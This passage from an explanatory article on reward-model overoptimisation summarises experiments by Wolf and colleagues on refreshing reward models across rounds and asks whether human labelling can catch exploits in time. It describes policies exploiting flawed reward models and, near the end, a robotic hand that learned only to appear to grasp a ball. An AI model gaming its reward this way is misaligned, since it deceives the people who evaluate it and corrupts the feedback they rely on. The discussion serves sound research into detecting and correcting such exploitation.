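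Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds in a simulation, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the large model chose the better one, and a new, much smaller reward model was trained on the choices. The policy then trained against this new reward model for 6,000 steps.

Refreshing helped a great deal. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score also narrowed. However, most versions of the method gained less after the third round, which does not fit a formula in which every round adds the same amount. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round.

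The procedure mattered as much as the number of rounds. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. Resetting the policy to the original model at the start of every round was the safest choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, an overoptimised policy did not recover. Its responses had become less varied, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Continuing from the previous policy is the version closest to the formula, since distances add up only if each round starts where the last one ended.

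Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights, which resembles LoRA scaling. This version improved steadily but could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. They expect it to do better with larger reward models, and their results with one about twice the size suggest that it would.

#### Can feedback keep up?

The main objection to refreshing is that a policy may find an exploit faster than people can correct it. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an exploit when the developer collects 2,000 responses for labelling. The sample then has an 82% chance of missing the exploit entirely. If the exploit's odds then grow by 10% per update, as in the earlier example of missing punctuation, half of all responses will contain it after 97 updates, and a round may last for thousands of updates.

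The next round of labels would contain about a thousand examples of the exploit, so the new reward model could probably learn to penalise it. In this case, refreshing lets the developer correct the exploitation afterwards but does not prevent it. This may be why returning to the original policy while keeping all the data worked so well for Wolf and colleagues. The developer discards the policy that learned the exploit but keeps the examples that expose it. However, each round then has to repeat the useful training too. Shorter rounds would catch exploits sooner but require people to label outputs more often.

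Refreshing also works only if people recognise the exploit. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If the same people had labelled new attempts from the same angle, they would have rewarded the trick again. The simulations by Gao, Wolf and their colleagues cannot show this failure, because they replaced the human judges with a model whose judgements were correct by definition.
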